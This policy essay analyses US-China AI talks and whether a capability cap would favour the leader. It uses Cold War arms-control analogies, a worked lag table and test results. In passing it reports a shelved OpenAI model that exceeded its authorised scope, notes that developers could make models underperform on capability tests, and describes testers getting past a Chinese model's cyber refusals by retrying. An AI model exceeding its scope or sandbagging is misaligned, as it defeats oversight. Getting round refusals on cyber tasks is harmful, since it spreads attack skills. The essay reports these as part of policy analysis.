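Trump and Xi met in late September. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement that The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. The channel does not limit anyone's models, but it would give each government some information about accidents in the other country. Based on the Leuven model, that information could be useful.

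In the autumn some American analysts argued that the United States could slow AI development without an agreement with China. Parrack (2026) wrote in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* on 29 October that it could do so because it had far more computing power than China. ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out later. If these analysts were right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for China.

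On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined an American law that would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei praised the new incident channel in a footnote. But he described his aim as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. To restrain China, he backed three bills, listed in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

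By the end of November, Amodei had worked out the American side of his plan in more detail, but he still had not offered to relax the export controls in return for Chinese restraint. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, complained that Amodei had said little about international coordination. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thought that making superhuman AI safe would take many years of slower development. He thought the American lead was far shorter than that, so an agreement with China was probably necessary.

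Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he named MIRI's draft treaty as one possible model. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's plan would begin by using up some of the American lead, which Amodei's plan would first try to increase. A pause that China could observe might be more convincing than a promise, but the United States would lose part of its lead before knowing whether China would give anything in return.

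Either plan would depend on inspection, and the first attempts at it were running into problems even inside American companies. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and OpenAI had committed to do the same. But thezvi wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, in order to protect their intellectual property. American officials had similar second thoughts about Soviet inspectors in 1987.

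## Whether a cap on unbuilt AI is lopsided

Chinese officials could object to a limit on future AI as Brezhnev objected to the zero option, but only if the limit required China to give up something it already had. A capability cap alone would not require that, but some of the demands that Americans want to make alongside a slowdown would.

### The comparison with 1981

Both countries have capable AI systems in use and are planning better ones, which was not true of the two sides in the INF talks of 1981. The United States is ahead in both deployed and planned systems.

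A pure cap would let every company keep its existing models, so both countries would give up only models that nobody had built. If negotiators set the cap at the level of the best American model, American companies would give up more, because they were about to pass that level while Chinese companies still had room below it. SALT II's final ceiling on missile launchers and bombers had a similar effect, because it left the United States room to add some.

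Brezhnev could also doubt that the Pershing II would ever arrive, whereas Chinese leaders have much less reason to doubt that better American models are coming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists five models that set a new record on its general index between December 2025 and June 2026, all of them American. By promising not to build the next one, the United States would therefore be giving up a model that was almost certainly coming.

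A deal would again trade existing things for planned ones if negotiators also demanded that the trailing state give up something it uses now. For example, Washington might offer to stop at today's frontier if Chinese companies gave up the computing power they rent abroad and stopped distilling American models. China would lose both as soon as the deal took effect, in return for a promise not to build models that nobody had trained yet. This deal is hypothetical, because Amodei wanted these restrictions but did not offer a cap in exchange.

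China might give up a lot under such a deal. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. That alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets China make up roughly half of it. If so, giving up distillation could eventually double the American lead. The estimate is rough, and distillation is not the only reason Chinese companies keep up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also credits their engineers, who have learned to get more out of fewer chips.

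Some demands about chips avoid this effect. A ban on future sales withholds chips that China does not have yet. MIRI's draft treaty would move existing chips into monitored data centres, but it would do so in both countries, and the United States would have far more chips to open to inspectors.

### A cap and a slowdown in numbers

In October a Bloomberg Businessweek article, published in Spanish by El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), said it was unclear how a slowdown would change the competitive balance. The effect depends largely on the kind of slowdown.

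Epoch AI's index combines scores from many tests into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If we round this up to 15, and if the trailing state is four months behind, it trails by five points.

| Arrangement | Leader's pace (points a year) | Trailing state's pace (points a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 15 | 15 | Gap stays at 5 points, or 4 months |
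| Cap at today's frontier | 0 | 15 until it reaches the cap | Level after 4 months |
| Each stops where it is | 0 | 0 | Gap stays at 5 points |
| Both halve their pace | 7.5 | 7.5 | Gap stays at 5 points, but becomes 8 months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 7.5 | 15 | Level after 8 months |

Under the cap, the trailing state closes the five-point gap in four months and then has to stop too. If both countries halve their pace (a proportional slowdown), the trailing state needs eight months to gain five points and is still five points behind. If only the leader halves its pace, the gap shrinks by 7.5 points a year and closes in eight months.

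Eight months appears twice only because the example halves the pace. If the leader alone slowed to three-quarters of its old pace, the trailing state would need 16 months to catch up. If both states slowed that much, the lag would grow from four months to a little over five.

*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes two ways of measuring such a lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the trailing state is now. If both countries halved their pace, it would rise gradually from four months to eight. The forward-looking lag is how long the trailing state will need to reach the leader's present level. It would be eight months from the first day of the slowdown, and a Chinese official planning ahead would notice that immediately.

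Two treaties that both sound equal could have opposite effects. A single ceiling that rose by 7.5 points a year would at first hold back only the leader, so the trailing state would catch up in eight months. A limit of 7.5 points a year on each country's progress would keep the trailing state behind for as long as the treaty lasted. Reagan and Andropov had much the same disagreement over whether to compare what each side had left or what each side gave up.

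### How far behind China is

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones between January and late May 2026. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI has released some open ones.

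The five-point gap is also only a calculated figure. Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that gap would take about seven months to close. The lag Epoch AI reports is shorter because it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the older model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter rule the lag would be six months. If the gap in the example were eight points, the trailing state would need more than six months to reach the cap, and halving both countries' pace would put it almost 13 months behind.

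Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Epoch AI's later scores show how quickly the figure can change. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on its list, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was about nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and American companies had passed its level seven months earlier. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which cut the gap to about five points and the lag to just over four months. No Chinese model on the list had beaten Kimi K3 by the start of September, so the lag had grown again, to almost six months. The worked example therefore fits the two countries well in mid-July 2026, but less well before and after.

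Government testers have found similar lags with different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber skills.

| Tester and date | Models and skills | Lag |
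|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading open models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. They had gained ground by 2026, when it found a lag of about four months on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and up to seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about anything except cyber skills.

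Kimi K3 shows why that warning is sensible. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten one of Anthropic's recent models in a popular ranking, and suggested that America's lead might be gone. But the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. A cap that covered only cyber skills would leave Chinese companies much more room than one based on general ability.

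The gap sounds smallest as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". The five-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's scale is also about 3 per cent of Claude Fable 5's score of 162. But zero on that scale does not mean zero ability, so the percentage means very little. Qi cites a similar figure, 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's AI Index. It comes from a ranking based on people choosing between two models' answers. In March, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, that 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

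The lag may grow again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Giving a lead away or locking it in

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him. He was right to worry if the proposal is a cap at today's frontier, because Chinese companies could catch up within months. The United States would also lose more than a few months' advantage. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model on Epoch AI's index was American, because American companies kept advancing while Chinese ones caught up with their older work. A four-month lead can last for years if American companies keep advancing,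 and a cap would stop them from doing so.

It is harder to know how large a lead would satisfy people who make this complaint. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American policies imply a larger lead is always better, and that much of the anxiety comes from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. Officials might have a good reason not to name a number in public, since Beijing would treat it as a target. But officials who would find no lead large enough are objecting to restraint itself, and better terms would not win them over.

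Ma Jihua and other Chinese experts made the opposite complaint, that the leading country wants a slowdown to protect its lead. The complaint is fair for a proportional slowdown, which would preserve the gap in points and lengthen it in months, but not for a common ceiling. Chinese companies could reach that ceiling while American ones waited.

MIRI's draft treaty is more vulnerable to Ma's complaint than a cap on capability would be, because it limits the computing power used for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that OpenAI used perhaps ten times as many for GPT-5. Both are above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴, so a Chinese company could not train another Kimi K2.5, let alone a model that matched the best American ones. Like Putin's moratorium, the limit would favour the side that already had the systems.

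Even if their models were equally capable, the United States could run many more copies at once than China, and it would be better placed to pull ahead again if the cap ended. Chinese companies, however, often charge less. In a test reported by El Financiero, journalists had seven models build a mock website for a coffee shop. The work cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A cap would make it harder for Anthropic to justify its price by offering a better model, although one of OpenAI's cheaper models did the job for $4.35.

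### What counts as unbuilt

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. OpenAI has already trained the model, so it is more like a finished battleship that has not joined the fleet than like the Pershing II, which was still in development in 1981.

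A treaty would have to decide how to count a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If the cap were set at the level of the best public model and Astra was above it, OpenAI would have to delete Astra or lock it away, and the United States would be giving up something that existed. If the cap were set at Astra's level, OpenAI could keep the model and Chinese companies would have further to go to reach the cap. If that level were a hypothetical five points above the public frontier, the trailing state in the example would need eight months to catch up instead of four. Japan and the United States had a similar quarrel in 1921 over whether the battleship Mutsu was finished.

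A ban on releasing such models would not be enough, because a company could still use them privately to design their successors. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how good such models are. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap leaves out models without enough public test results, and Epoch warns that the true gap may therefore be larger.

A model still in training is more like one of Hughes's half-built ships. Inspectors could in principle count the operations already completed, much as he counted construction. But unlike a half-built battleship, a partly trained model can often be saved and used.

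Models for which companies have ordered chips or begun data centres are further off, and superhuman AI, which has no settled design or date, is more distant still. A promise not to build superhuman AI resembles a promise to give up SDI in 1986, because it requires little immediate sacrifice and negotiators would struggle to define what it covers. It might still be easier to obtain than a cap on next year's models, because neither country can be sure of building superhuman AI first.

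### Copying, hiding and ownership

The worked example assumes each country's progress is independent of the other's, as missile production largely was. But Chinese companies learn from American models, so their pace depends partly on American progress. Under a cap, Chinese companies could keep learning from the best permitted American model until they matched it, which would help them reach the cap. After that, any company trying to break the cap would have no better model to copy and would probably advance more slowly.

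Open models also cannot be scrapped, since AISI points out that their developers permanently lose the ability to withdraw them or control who uses them. Brezhnev could have destroyed every SS-20, but Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3 from people who have downloaded it. A zero option for existing Chinese models is therefore impossible, and any demand that China give up something it has would have to concern chips, computing power or distillation.

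Hidden training would be a problem for both countries, but a bigger one for China. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power, so it could hide a training run of a given size in a much smaller share of its data centres. Both governments would need intrusive inspections to trust each other's promises.

A cap on capability also depends on tests, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Developers already seem to adjust their models to do well on tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The risk that developers will manipulate test results is a good argument for limiting computing power as well, even though such a limit can favour the country that is ahead.

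Reagan could cancel the Pershing II because his government owned it, but American AI models belong to companies with different interests. In August 2026 the best models from Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored slightly below Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. A cap at the American frontier would let China catch up with the United States, and it would also let Meta and xAI catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies would therefore support or oppose a cap because of how it affected their American rivals.

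### Dangers to the country that builds it

The Pershing II threatened the Soviet Union, not the United States, so cancelling it would have been mainly an American concession. By contrast, a powerful AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm the country that built it as well as everyone else. Amodei wanted to slow down partly for that reason.

This makes an American promise easier to believe, since the United States would have its own reasons to keep it, but harder to trade for Chinese concessions. A Chinese negotiator could ask why China should concede anything for a step that Americans should want to take anyway, and could point out that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without asking China for anything.

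China would still gain from an agreement that prevented accidents. The United States would gain from Chinese restraint for the same reason, and also because open Chinese models spread dangerous skills without reliable safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused to help with a cyber task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Slower frontier development would give defenders more time to prepare before such models reached a dangerous level.

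If both governments believed in the danger, each would accept a cap mainly for its own safety, and the exact size of the lead would matter less. If only the American government believed in it, the Chinese government would see American restraint as an opportunity. Chinese regulators have written about losing control of AI, but they have not said how much progress they would give up to avoid it.

### Changing the offer

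Washington could propose a common ceiling to answer the charge that a cap locks in a lead. If critics objected that the cap gave a lead away, Washington could set the ceiling some distance above today's most advanced AI, or ask both countries to slow down before reaching it.

Combining a slowdown with a ceiling would give each side part of what it wanted, because the United States would keep its lead for a while and China would have a date by which it could be equal. Suppose both countries in the example halved their pace and agreed on a ceiling 7.5 points above today's best model. The United States would reach the ceiling after 12 months and stop. China would stay five points behind for that year, then close the gap over the next eight months. The 1987 treaty's timetable similarly brought unequal arsenals level over time.

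Both countries would have reasons to cheat on this schedule. The leading country might refuse to stop after 12 months, when its promise would first require a sacrifice. The trailing country might speed up during the year it was supposed to stay behind. Inspections would have to begin before either country had given up much, and each would need the right to resume its old pace if the other broke the terms.

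Demands about present assets need a different answer. Washington could leave these demands out of the agreement, although it would probably keep its export controls anyway. Or it could offer an equally concrete concession in return. For example, if Beijing opened its data centres to inspectors and stopped unauthorised distillation, the United States could allow Chinese companies more computing power for uses that the agreement permitted.

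Renting computing power to China would be safer for the United States than selling it chips, because the United States could cut off access if China broke the agreement but could not take back chips already there. Amodei wanted to end this kind of access, but if American officials could monitor it, offering it in a deal might be more valuable than ending it.
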